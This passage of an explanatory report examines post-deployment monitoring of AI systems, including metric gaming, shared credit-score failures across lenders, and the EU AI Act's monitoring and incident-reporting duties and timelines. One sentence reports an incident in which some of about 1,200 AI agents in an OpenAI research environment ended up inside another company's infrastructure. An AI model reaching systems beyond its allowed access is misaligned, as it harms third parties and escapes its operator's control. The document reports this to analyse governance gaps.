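An operator can reduce the damage by keeping at least one measure of the same quality that isn't tied to any reward. At micro1, for example, reviewers' overall impression of a pre-release version of the company's agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while their scores for the nine aspects on their checklist barely moved. A team whose bonus depended on the checklist would have had no financial reason to address the drop. Nearly all of these scores came from one reviewer, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The regression never reached candidates, but the records don't show whether the reviewer's scores were the reason.

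If a rewarded measure improves and an unrewarded measure of the same quality doesn't, the reward has probably changed the measure more than the quality. Abolishing rewards also causes problems, because busy people neglect numbers that nobody asks about. It seems safer to reward staff for finishing investigations on time than for what the indicator shows.

### Who can act

An operator can restore an old version of its own system, lower the limit on what agents may settle alone, retrain them, change supplier, or pay back the people it underpaid. But nobody has this power over failures that several operators share.

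When the three lenders rely on the same credit score, 8% of applicants get no loan anywhere. If one lender dropped the score and judged every application independently, 10% of applicants would still be rejected by both of the others, and that lender would reject a fifth of them. That would leave 2% of applicants with no offer, or 2,000 people in 100,000 instead of 8,000. One lender could therefore undo most of the harm, but its own rejection rate would stay at 20%, it would have to pay to replace the score, and it can't see from its own records that the problem exists.

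According to an opinion piece in Social Europe, the law is poorly equipped for such cases because legal responsibility depends on finding an actor whose action caused a harm, whereas a collective failure can arise from thousands of acceptable actions. The piece proposes that AI governance follow financial regulation, which shifted its focus after repeated crises from the safety of single banks to the resilience of the whole system. Its main example is an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI research environment exchanged messages and some ended up inside another company's infrastructure. The incident shows collective behaviour, but one company ran the agents, so the lenders better illustrate the problem of responsibility.

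### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers are the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems must run a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risk, as activeMind.legal's *Article 72* sets out. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. "Where relevant", they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

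In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans |
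| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The monitoring duty in Article 72 was not postponed, but it can have little practical effect before December 2027 because its purpose is to check compliance with requirements that were. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the legislators chose fixed dates rather than dates tied to the publication of standards.

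Several kinds of slow change fall outside these duties, even for a single operator. A private company's system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Its behaviour could drift for years because its claimants or cases change, even if its design stays the same. The recital that explains the rule uses the phrase "any significant change", which leaves the same gap for a series of small updates as the Canadian guide does. The invented insurer might not be covered at all, because Legal 500's examples of high-risk uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the settlement of motor or home claims.

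*Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to report serious incidents. That helps with sudden failures, but people are unlikely to see a £10 shortfall on each of several thousand claims as an incident.

The gap is wider at the level of the ecosystem. Each provider monitors its own system against the Act's requirements, and three lenders could all meet them while rejecting the same people. The clause on interaction doesn't clearly help, because the lenders' systems are similar but never interact. Article 72 doesn't require any provider to combine results across companies, and none would have the data to do it.

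The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, comes closest to a wider view. It now has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to retain their data and give it access to their systems. However, the regulation gives it these powers to enforce each company's obligations, and every company may be meeting its obligations during a shared failure. Some systems that financial institutions provide are also exempt from the Office's authority.

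The Commission could narrow the gap with its template for monitoring plans. If the template defined a few indicators, such as rejection rates by group and the name of the underlying model, authorities could at least combine figures from different providers. They would still need to link records across lenders to find applicants whom every lender rejects, and a voluntary template can't require that.
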